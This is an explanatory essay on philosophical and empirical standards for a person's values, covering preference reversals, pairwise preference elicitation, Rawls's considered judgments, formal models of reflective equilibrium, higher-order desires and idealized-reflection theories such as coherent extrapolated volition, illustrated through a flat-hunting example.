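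Suppose Ana chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but asks $4 to give up the safe bet and $6 to give up the long shot. Her prices imply that she values the long shot more, which contradicts her choice. If she would also pay the prices she asks, a trader could exploit this by selling her the long shot for $6, letting her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buying the safe bet back for $4. Ana would then have no bet and $2 less than she started with, and the trader could repeat the process.

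Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the chance of losing. The $16 therefore raises the price they set on the long shot, while the 99% has more influence on a direct choice. On this view, Ana constructed a preference each time, partly in response to the form of the question, rather than reporting a single ranking she already had.

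She may instead have a settled preference that one of the questions measures badly, and the reversal alone cannot rule this out. But then we need a reason to trust one answer over the other, and immediacy cannot be that reason because both answers were immediate. If immediate judgment constitutes her values, she values each bet more than the other.

People can still have firm preferences. The two bets have almost the same average payoff, and Ana would be unlikely to reverse if one of them paid ten times as much. But different ways of deciding are most likely to disagree when the options are close. With the commute-first weights, Ana's table favoured A by only 0.2 points. She might well say "B" when asked which flat she prefers, and still name a higher rent for A when asked the most she would pay for each.

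### What a single choice hides

Asking only one kind of question would avoid such reversals, but the answers can still leave out a lot. Developers of automated systems often learn what a person wants by asking them to make many choices, each between two outcomes. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examine what goes wrong if the person has several priorities that can conflict, which they call internal pluralism.

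Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers. If that person wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family, they may be unable to settle on an answer. They may also have no answer if the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, because neither priority applies. Flanigan and Si call the first state conflict and the second indifference. A questionnaire that forces a choice records both as a vote for one option.

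Their model separates the two by adding up the evidence for each option on its own. Each priority that favours an option contributes its weight multiplied by how strongly it favours that option. If s⁺ is the total for one option and s⁻ the total for the other, then

r = s⁺ + s⁻

κ = s⁺ − s⁻

Here r measures how much the person's priorities bear on the choice, and κ measures how far those priorities favour one side. A low r means the person is indifferent, while a high r with a comparatively small κ means they are conflicted.

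Suppose s⁺ is 0.45 and s⁻ is 0.40 in the choice about the mother, while a trivial choice has totals of 0.05 and 0. Then κ is 0.05 in both, but r is 0.85 for the choice about the mother and 0.05 for the trivial one. The usual models of forced choice depend only on κ. With the formula and noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations, such a model would give the slightly favoured option a 62% chance of being chosen in both cases. The pattern of answers would therefore look the same even if the person agonized over the first choice and barely noticed the second.

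Real people do seem to struggle with such choices. Flanigan and Si reexamined 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which each participant made three choices between kidney patients. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live twenty more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed some sign of indecision, although the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. Eight showed signs in at least two of their three choices.

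A priority can also disappear from the answers completely. Suppose someone wants a rule for giving out two equally useful goods, one at a time, to a relative and a stranger, and gives fairness 90% of the weight and family 10%. If a questionnaire asks who should get the first good, the fair choice is whoever won't get the second, which could be either person. In Flanigan and Si's model these two possibilities cancel out, so the small preference for family decides the answer, and the same happens with the second good. A system that takes both answers at face value will conclude that the person cares only about family and give the relative both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome scores 0.1, while giving one good to each scores 0.95.

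The cancellation is exact only if the person gives equal weight to both possibilities for the other good. Many people would ask what happens to that good. Someone who has to answer at once has little chance to ask, but a week of thought wouldn't help much either if the form only allowed a choice between two names. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities, and their simulations indicate that letting people report indecision would also reduce the number of questions needed.

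### Averaging immediate verdicts

Averaging many first impressions can improve the immediate standard. As with the scores in Ana's table, independent errors tend to cancel out, so a headache on one visit hardly changes the average. An error that affects every visit remains.

Suppose her rating of B relative to A varies from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the variations are independent. Suppose also that she always visits on a Sunday, when there are no lorries, and that this raises B's rating by 1 point each time. After n visits, the typical error in her average is

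√(1² + 2²/n)

This is about 2.2 points after one visit and 1.1 after sixteen. More visits will bring it closer to 1, but never below. Averaging over many people wouldn't help if they all came on Sundays.

Anyone who calls the extra point an error is already treating the average as evidence of Ana's values rather than as the values themselves. They are also relying on information about the street and some thought about how she would live, and her first impressions provided neither.

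The average also depends on which questions go into it. Suppose Ana favours the safe bet 80% of the time when she chooses directly, but only 20% of the time when she sets prices. If three quarters of the questions are direct choices, she favours the safe bet 65% of the time. If only a quarter are, the figure is 35%, so by this average she prefers the other bet.

Counting only verdicts that stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded would avoid this. But then no verdict on the two bets would count, and the same may be true of many other close choices. The verdicts that do count could still reflect a shared bias, because a prejudice can produce the same immediate reaction every time.

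More answers can't recover everything that a single choice hides. An even split between two options could mean that Ana is torn or that she doesn't care. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly, as fairness did with the two goods, no number of these pairwise choices can reveal its weight.

Collecting enough first impressions is hard, because by her tenth visit to flat B, Ana will remember what she said before and will probably have begun to wonder why she said it. Leaving out the visits when she was tired, rushed or unaware of the lorries would make the average a better guide to what she values, but it would also bring it much closer to a considered judgment.

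## Considered judgment as the standard

If Ana leaves out the visits when she was tired or unaware of the lorries, she sorts her verdicts by the conditions in which she made them. John Rawls did this for moral verdicts in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He starts with competent judges, who have at least normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, look for reasons on both sides, are willing to reconsider, and can imagine other people's interests as their own. Only some of the judgments they make count as considered.

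The judge must not stand to suffer or personally gain from the verdict. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and the judge must first have looked into the facts and let everyone concerned state their side. The judge must feel certain of the verdict, and competent judges must generally reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

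Because of this last condition, a considered judgment is a whole judgment made carefully, not a decomposed one. Rawls lets the judge investigate thoroughly, think through the effects of different decisions, and even use a common-sense rule such as "people ought to keep their promises". But the judgment itself is only about which interest should win, given the facts, and contains no reasons.

Rawls includes the condition because he wants to use considered judgments to test principles. A verdict that a judge worked out from a principle is no evidence for that principle. For the same reason, Rawls refuses to define competent judges by the principles they accept. Similarly, a preference that Ana has read off her table is a poor test of the table.

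Ana's choice of flat fails some of the other conditions too. She has a great deal to gain from it, and no one else has a competing claim. A friend deciding which of two sisters should get the sunny bedroom would come closer to what Rawls had in mind. His later description, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is looser. It counts judgments as considered when the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply, because the people making them are calm and confident, have no stake in the matter and want to get it right. Considered judgments can also be general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying in 1974 that people have them "at all levels of generality". Even so, applying the idea to Ana's choice means dropping the requirement that she have no stake, since she will live in the flat.

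The conditions on certainty and agreement can leave hard cases without a considered judgment. If a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls says that none of their verdicts is a considered judgment. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a firm basis for a theory, but awkward in a standard for comparing methods of reasoning, because the methods are most likely to disagree on hard cases.

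### Revising a principle and then a verdict

Considered judgments can conflict with one another or with principles that seem right. Reflective equilibrium is Rawls's name for the state people reach when they have removed such conflicts by revising both their judgments and their principles. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe the usual procedure. A person starts with some commitments, tries to capture them in a theory or a few principles, and adjusts each in turn until the two fit.

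Suppose Ana holds three views, which Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, draws from the philosophical literature on runaway trolleys:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may switch a trolley onto another track, where it will kill one workman instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

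She first tries the principle that one should always save as many lives as possible. It fits her verdict on the switch, but it would also require the judge to frame the innocent person and the bystander to push the man. Ana is surer that these acts are wrong than she is of the principle, so she gives the principle up.

Next she tries the principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. This fits her verdicts on the judge and the bridge but forbids using the switch. Ana reconsiders her verdict on the switch and suspects that she accepted the killing only because pulling a lever made it feel remote. She changes the verdict, and her principle now fits her judgments.

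Rawls had already allowed for this kind of change in 1951. People often blame others for character traits they could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When shown that this conflicts with a rule they accept, people frequently keep the rule and withdraw the blame. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to find a mistaken belief or a bias that explains the rejected judgment. Ana's suspicion about the lever, if true, would be such an explanation.

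So far Ana has compared only cases and principles, which makes this a narrow reflective equilibrium. A wide one also includes background theories from science and philosophy, as Norman Daniels set out in 1979. Ana might read about the psychology of physical contact, and about whether it matters morally that a death is a means or a side effect. The framed prisoner and the man on the bridge die as means of saving the five, whereas the workman's death does not help anyone. If Ana comes to think this difference matters, she can adopt a principle against killing people as a means and return to her original verdict on the switch.

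The general description of reflective equilibrium does not determine which revision someone should make. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) gives the example of someone who believes in maximizing average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. That person could ignore the intuition that eugenics is wrong, postpone judging the case, change the principle, or change how closely a case must resemble the principle's central examples for the principle to apply. Critics also complain that the procedure is circular, although Nelson Goodman, who described it earlier for rules of logic, thought the circle was virtuous.

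### Giving the equilibrium a score

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turn the method into a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. An "achievement function" then scores each combination of commitments and theory:

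Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The weights a, s and f are not negative and add up to 1. Each of the three terms is 1 at its best.

**Account** measures how well the theory matches the current commitments:

account = 1 − (D/N)²

N is the number of sentences, not counting their negations. D goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view. Because the model squares the result, a further mismatch counts more heavily when the fit is already bad.

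**Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²

Here p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences they imply, including the principles themselves.

**Faithfulness** measures how much of the starting point survives:

faithfulness = 1 − (L/N)²

L is the number of initial commitments that the person has since dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

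Ana's example has four sentences: the three verdicts and the principle against killing one to save five. She starts with the verdicts and has no view on the principle. The table uses three sets of weights to score three positions she could end up in. Each set lists the weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness, in that order.

| Where Ana ends up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z at 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Z at 0.10, 0.35, 0.55 | Z at 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 |
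|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the principle and reverses the switch verdict | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | **0.994** | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Accepts the principle and keeps the switch verdict | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 | **0.994** | 0.969 |
| Rejects the principle and keeps the three verdicts as a list | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 | **0.988** |

Freivogel uses the first set of weights and also finds that Ana gives up her verdict on the switch. If account and faithfulness swap weights, she keeps the verdict alongside a principle that forbids it, so her commitments contradict each other. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this a reflective equilibrium, because they require consistency as well as the highest score. With those weights, Ana cannot reach an equilibrium from where she started. If systematicity hardly counts, she scores highest by giving up on a general principle and treating each verdict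 as its own principle.

All three outcomes start from the same moral views and the same logic. They differ in how much weight Ana should give a tidy theory relative to her original convictions, and people disagree about that too. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method should specify certain weights, whether the right weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose. They admit that the last option would leave the method with little specific advice and make it look arbitrary. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In this model, whether he is right depends on the weight given to faithfulness to the original convictions.

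The model also describes how a person reaches this result. The process alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and the best commitments for that theory, until nothing changes. The score never falls along the way, and the process always stops. Starting from 500 random sets of commitments, it stopped at the highest possible score 95% of the time. The score is measured by the same function that guides each step, so this figure shows how well the procedure maximizes that function. It doesn't show whether the function rewards the right things.

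### Whether people would end up in the same place

A standard would be more useful if everyone who reflected carefully reached the same answer. Freivogel tested this by generating 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and running the model from two random starting points in each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, in which the score is the highest possible and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. Of those 13,621 starting points, 77% led to only one equilibrium. The rest could reach different equilibria because the model breaks ties at random.

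Different starting points usually led to different equilibria. In the 2,444 pairs where each starting point had a single equilibrium, the two equilibria matched in 648, or 27%. Freivogel also tested for a weaker kind of agreement, in which two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. This was possible for 7% of pairs at the start and 31% at the end. Some of that increase must come from people resolving their own contradictions, since a set of commitments that contradicts itself cannot be compatible with any other.

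The process still rules out a great deal. Freivogel took another 30 structures and tried every possible starting point. In a typical structure, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only about 22 of these equilibria were different. Yet in every structure, each sentence belonged to at least one equilibrium, and so did its negation. So if people can start anywhere, this kind of reflection does not ensure that they all reach the same answer to any question.

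Baumgaertner and Lassiter found even less agreement with a different model, in which ten simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each person has a rule and some intuitions, and must resolve any clash between them. When they started with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases, they could reach different equilibria, because they resolved clashes differently and each choice restricted later ones. They diverged more when they had more intuitions, because they faced more clashes.

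These simulated people never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would help. Random sentences may also be a poor guide to real moral views, which have more in common to begin with. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the 2021 model and found that the results depended so heavily on the weights, the number of sentences and other settings that they could draw no general conclusion about the model's performance. We therefore cannot use the simulations to estimate how often real people would agree, but they do show that careful, consistent people can follow the method correctly and still disagree. Anyone who uses considered judgment as a standard thus has to say whose judgment it is.

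### Desires about desires

Reflective equilibrium makes a person's judgments fit together. Another approach is to ask which of their own desires they approve of. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks that, in a sense, a force other than his own will has moved him.

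Ana might be in a milder version of this position. She wants flat B, largely because of the light, but wishes sunny rooms did not sway her so easily. If her second-order desire shows what she really values, her liking for B counts for less. Christine Korsgaard applies a similar idea to morality in her reflective endorsement test, which is whether people still approve of their moral dispositions after examining them.

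Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that being about other desires gives it no authority over them. Perhaps Ana wishes she cared less about light because her mother used to laugh at people who fell for a pretty kitchen. Her liking for light might then be more her own than her wish to lose it. Appealing to a third-order desire would not help, because the same objection applies to it.

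Frankfurt had seen the threat of a regress. He answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so the person need not go through them one by one. Watson replied that this looks arbitrary unless something explains why the person may stop there. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the person to someone checking a sum, who can stop without being arbitrary once they are confident that another check would give the same answer.

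The comparison has limits. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and repeated checks are good evidence of that answer because they would probably expose a slip. If Ana is confident that more thought would not change her mind, she has reason to think her preference is stable. That is enough for someone who holds that stable approval constitutes what she values, but if her approval is only evidence of what she values, the influence of her mother's joke could persist however many times she reconsidered.

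### Does deliberation improve moral judgment?

Experiments can test whether deliberation changes moral judgments, but calling the change an improvement takes further argument. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to make some participants more reflective by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test before some moral dilemmas. Other participants took the test afterward. The test has three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

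Taking the test first made people more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to one person for a better overall result. People who did better on the test also gave more utilitarian answers. The experiment could not show whether their judgments were better, because that depends on whether utilitarian judgments are better.

The second experiment comes closer to measuring quality. Participants read Haidt's story about the brother and sister, followed by an argument that what the pair did was acceptable. The strong version was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception had ruled out in this case. The weak version was roughly that more lovemaking means more love in the world. Some participants could answer immediately, and others had to think for two minutes. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had the extra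 time. Deliberation seems to have worked as it should, if the researchers were right about which argument was better. The result also counts against an interpretation of Haidt's model in which private reasoning hardly ever matters.

Later evidence is mixed. Byrd cites several studies that failed to reproduce links between reflection and moral judgment, and others, including a 2014 study by Paxton, Greene and another colleague, in which prompting people to reflect had weak effects on their philosophical judgments. Some research also links reflection to deontological judgments, which give weight to duties and rights even when breaking them would produce a better result. Reflective people therefore do not simply lean towards utilitarianism. Byrd adds that it is not obvious why being good at resisting wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem should make someone's philosophical views better.

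In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise and reflection make moral judgments less biased. They gave professional philosophers and other academics trolley cases in different orders and a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem in different wordings. Some participants had to wait before answering and were told to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it.

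Order and wording had substantial effects on the philosophers, who did no better than the other academics. The delay and the instructions did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew these problems, claimed expertise on them, or said they already had a stable opinion.

Most people would want more deliberation than a pause in the middle of a questionnaire before calling a judgment considered. Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude the answers anyway, because the cases are hypothetical. But philosophers who thought their opinions were stable were as easily influenced as those who did not, which is a problem for any version of the standard that relies on people to report when their own judgment has settled. It would be safer to check for stability directly, by asking the same people again in a different order and with different wording.

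### What the standard has to specify

"What Ana thinks after considering the matter" could describe many different verdicts, so anyone using considered judgment as a standard has to specify several details, preferably before seeing which method those choices would favour.

The standard needs to specify how long a person should reflect. Two minutes made a difference in Paxton, Ungar and Greene's second experiment, while the pause in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had no detectable benefit. A week might be reasonable for choosing a flat, since Ana could hear the street on a weekday and see whether her enthusiasm lasts. Without a fixed period, other people could decide whether she had thought for long enough based on whether they liked her verdict.

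Another is how much information Ana needs. She should presumably know about the lorries and the service charge, but nobody can tell her everything. If the standard is the judgment she would make with all the relevant facts, it becomes a full-information theory, and her actual verdict can only be a guess at that judgment. If the standard is her actual judgment, someone has to list what she must find out first, and whoever writes the list influences her verdict. For example, including an hour on the street at six in the morning would favour A, while including a winter afternoon in each kitchen might favour B.

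Ana could also get her arguments from different sources. She could think alone, ask her sister, listen to the letting agent or consult an AI system. Rawls wanted the judge to hear everyone concerned, which guards against one-sidedness but does not fix the order in which they speak. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, an online discussion, includes the suggestion that one person might have several equilibria depending on the order of the arguments, or might never settle. Ana has some reason to trust her verdict if she reaches it whether she hears the case for A or the case for B first. If the order changes her verdict, the standard gives no single answer in her case.

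Finally, the standard has to specify whether she must give her reasons. Rawls did not require any, and considered judgments in his sense can draw on things the judge could not put into words. Other people could check written reasons, as they could Ana's table, but both give more weight to whatever is easy to write down. A considered judgment is therefore likely to agree with the table more often if it has to come with written reasons.

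## Idealized reflection as the standard

However many mornings Ana spends outside flat B, she has to decide at some point, with some facts unchecked and some arguments unheard. Theories of idealized reflection remove the stopping point. They ask what she would favour after a hypothetical procedure, P, that makes up for whatever she lacked. Their general form is

X is valuable for a person A if and only if, and because, A would favour X after going through P.

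Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls a view of this form idealizing subjectivism. The words "and because" are essential to it. Suppose quiet is good for people whatever anyone thinks of it, and Ana would learn this during P. She would then favour quiet because it is good. An idealizing subjectivist instead holds that quiet is good for Ana because she would favour it after P, which means that her idealized judgment constitutes her values.

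### Five versions of the procedure

Philosophers disagree about what P contains, and also about who goes through it and what the result settles.

| Theory | Whose reaction counts | What P supplies | What the reaction settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) | One imagined observer, the same for everyone | All nonmoral facts, perfect imagination, calm, consistency and no stake in the matter | What is morally right |
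| Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy (1979) | The person | Repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts | Which of the person's desires are rational |
| Peter Railton's informed adviser (1986) | A fully informed version of the person | Full and vivid information, and no errors of reasoning | What is good for the uninformed person |
| David Lewis's imaginative acquaintance (1989) | The speaker and people like them | The fullest possible imagining of the thing in question | What is worth wanting |
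| Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | Humanity | More knowledge, faster thought and changes of character that people wish for | What a very powerful AI should aim at |

Firth's observer doesn't care which flat suits Ana's tastes, and would be more useful for deciding which of two sisters should get the sunny bedroom. Firth gives the observer only nonmoral facts because his definition of rightness would be circular if the observer already knew what was right.

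Ana would carry out Brandt's procedure in her own mind. Whenever she felt drawn to flat B, she would picture the lorries at six in the morning as vividly as she could. If she still wanted B after doing this many times, her desire would count as rational.

Railton separates the adviser from the person who gets the advice. A fully informed Ana knows exactly how loud the lorries are, so she doesn't want to stand in the street and listen. But she might want the actual Ana, who doesn't know, to do so. Railton therefore asks what the informed Ana would want the actual Ana to want or pursue.

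Lewis's account requires less information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) points out that it requires accurate powers of imagination rather than knowledge of every truth. Ana would have to imagine a winter in flat B correctly, but she wouldn't have to know who laid the bricks. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who held a similar view about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs.

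Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) changes Ana's character as well as her information. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished they were, and act where the results agree. If Ana wishes that sunny rooms did not sway her so easily, they might hardly sway her extrapolated self. A reader of *Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by the writer Gwern, contrasts CEV with the philosophers' theories. Those theories already define a good life by what an informed person would want, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure asks hypothetical people which ethical theory to use, and they might choose a different one.

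### Room for error

All five theories allow, with good reason, that people's present judgments can be wrong. Greaves and Lederman note that some of a person's preferences are defective by the person's own standards, and that preferences can be circular, as when someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream. A theory could avoid these problems by making a person's good independent of what they want, but Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should then take an interest in their own good. Idealization is meant to allow for mistakes while keeping a person's good connected to what they want.

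Idealized reflection corrects some mistakes better than others. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy and takes him to the park. Doggo is actually a simple robot with no experiences. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. This one fact is enough to correct him because he wanted a real puppy to be happy all along.

Another example concerns Giovanni, who holds three views:

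- It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Giovanni can't consistently keep all three views. Learning that the charity was a fraud would remove the conflict, but suppose he knows that the donation would save the child. Carlsmith imagines that Giovanni would give up the third view if he had to drop one. Someone else with the same three views might give up the second and start donating. Both would then be consistent, and neither would have missed a fact. If only one of these revisions is what Giovanni values on reflection, then P must include a rule for weighing his intuition about the suit against his sense that distance doesn't matter, and more information about suits, children or charities wouldn't supply that rule.

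Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose present attitudes may be mistaken. He considers Alfred's the only straightforward case of someone being factually wrong about how to get what he already wants. He suspects that idealizing subjectivism appeals to people partly because they mistake it for the familiar practice of correcting such errors.

The difference is clearer with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. They could find out what Clippy values by reading the code, without idealizing Clippy. If they did make it far better informed, they could check that the goal was still there. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such place where their values are written. Their beliefs, values and habits are entangled, and P is supposed to make coherent values out of them. So nobody can test P by checking whether it has preserved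 the person's values, because on this theory those values are whatever P produces.

### Whether one mind can compare every life

Supplying the information may be impossible too. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that defining a person's well-being by their fully informed preferences is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism* outlines his argument as a series of options, each with its own problem.

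If informed Ana learns about possible lives only from descriptions, she may miss information that she could get only by living them. But if she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers hundreds of kisses cannot find out what a kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody. Similarly, if flat B would be Ana's first home of her own, an adviser who remembers forty earlier homes could not experience it as Ana would.

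Wiping the adviser's memory between lives would solve this problem, but then each verdict would come from inside a different life, and she may prefer whichever life she has just lived. When all her memories return, somebody has to weigh these verdicts, and it is unclear from whose outlook. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), thinks the limitations that the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

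Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticizes the same ideal, which she describes as a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives. According to a review by Norlin (1995), one of her two main objections is that the adviser may care about things the actual person does not. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, the adviser has to empathize with them, but if the woman herself lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

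Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change a person's tastes, so one person can compare the two. But appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of person than appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no independent personality on which to base a preference.

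*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a related problem that would remain even if the adviser knew everything: the life you choose determines the preferences by which you would judge it. For example, if you marry, you will develop high standards for marriage and wish you had stayed single. If you stay single, your standards will be lower and you will wish you had married. Both preferences could rest on accurate information.

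Defenders have several replies. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals about who to be among their motivations, so the adviser starts with those ideals. *Against utilitarianism* reports that he also thinks a large enough memory could let one adviser appreciate very different points of view. The essay mentions Anton Tupa, who argues that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without adopting its outlook, and Stephen Campbell, who would accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern's own criticism is that Sobel requires an adviser who never errs, a test any moral theory would fail.

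Norlin thinks Rosati has described some difficult problems without showing that the adviser is impossible. He also notes that her objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options, and may not apply if it means everything the person is capable of knowing.

This smaller requirement would be enough for Ana's choice. A few years in either flat would leave her recognizably the same person, and she could probably compare them well enough from memory, even though she would have to live in one before the other. The objections are stronger when a choice would change what she cares about, such as whether to have children or join a religious order. But if P supplies only what Ana is capable of knowing, it is more like an unusually thorough considered judgment, and someone again has to decide how much knowledge is enough.

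### Why a subjectivist would idealize at all

Even if idealized Ana is possible, a subjectivist still has to explain why her preferences should count. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) compares idealization to keeping a watch's battery charged. People have reason to do this because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery can make the reading wrong. If the reading determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, and this reason would disappear. Idealizers say that Ana's responses make things good for her, so Enoch asks why they want to improve the conditions in which she responds, unless they tacitly assume there is a right answer that she might miss.

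An idealizer could reply that actual desires give implausible results. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because one could adjust many theories to produce the results one wanted. It doesn't help much to add that people ordinarily trust informed desires more. According to Enoch, they do so because they think information helps them discover what is good, a view that subjectivists reject. He allows that a subjectivist might openly propose to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel replies that Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

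Sobel's main answer is that the information does help Ana get something right, namely what the options are like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them and make sure that toothpaste doesn't affect the first taste. They can design the test without any view about which flavour should win. Similarly, if Ana wants flat B because she wrongly thinks the street is quiet, she wants a flat that doesn't exist. Sobel says that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", which gives someone who grounds value in desire a reason to prefer them.

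He also disputes Enoch's claim that subjectivists should start with actual desires because a person's good must engage them as they actually are. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and they don't feel alienated from the preferences they would have if they knew the restaurants as well as the locals do.

Sobel's answer works for the lorries, but it supports only those parts of P that give Ana a more accurate picture of her options. It doesn't justify making her calmer or more consistent, or turning her into the person she wishes she were. Giovanni could have a perfect forecast of both choices and still not know which of his views to give up. Enoch was not persuaded either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

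Other subjectivists avoid hypothetical desires. Donald Hubin uses people's actual intrinsic desires, which are their desires for things for their own sake. If Ana moved into B and hated it, her disappointment would suggest that she had never wanted B for its own sake. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives priority to desires a person identifies with more strongly. Enoch replies that both still have to explain why these desires count and others don't. Murphy also defends a theory based on actual desires. Dorsey takes an intermediate position, that subjectivism does require idealized attitudes but not in the way most subjectivists think.

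Under theories based on actual desires, Ana does not have to follow a stranger's wishes. These theories also handle factual mistakes if she already has a desire the facts bear on, such as her wish for quiet. But Giovanni's actual attitudes conflict, and consulting them is not enough to resolve the conflict.

### The galaxy-sized adviser

Carlsmith asks what someone with full information would be like. No human brain could hold all that information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and calls him "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is "kind of like happiness", but probably not conscious.

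Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which he understands and likes. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. If P is the process that produced galaxy Joe, the theory implies that galaxy Joe is right, since his attitudes determine what is valuable for Carlsmith. But Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just acquired alien tastes.

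Carlsmith develops the point with a dog called Fido. Someone deciding whether to have Fido put down would hardly ask what Fido would want if he had a brain the size of a galaxy. If that being has no authority over Fido, it isn't obvious why galaxy Joe should have authority over Joe. Carlsmith calls this a hazy worry rather than a precise objection. Still, it goes beyond Enoch's question, because galaxy Joe presumably forecasts both worlds perfectly but no longer reacts to them as Carlsmith does.

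A less exotic example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. If P gives her full information, she presumably has to read it. She would now call its effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a better way to live.

Carlsmith considers a test for telling the two apart: be suspicious of any influence that would work whatever its content, such as a speaker who could persuade people of anything. But love of one's home town partly fits that description, because someone who grew up elsewhere would probably have loved another town. And the novel may pass the test, since it might work because of what it says.

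The order in which a person learns things could also matter. Carlsmith points out that people's values often depend on accidents. Someone might fall in love with a woman who admires the Stoics, follow her to another state, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. A person going through P would eventually have every relevant experience and read every relevant book, but their final values might still depend on the order.

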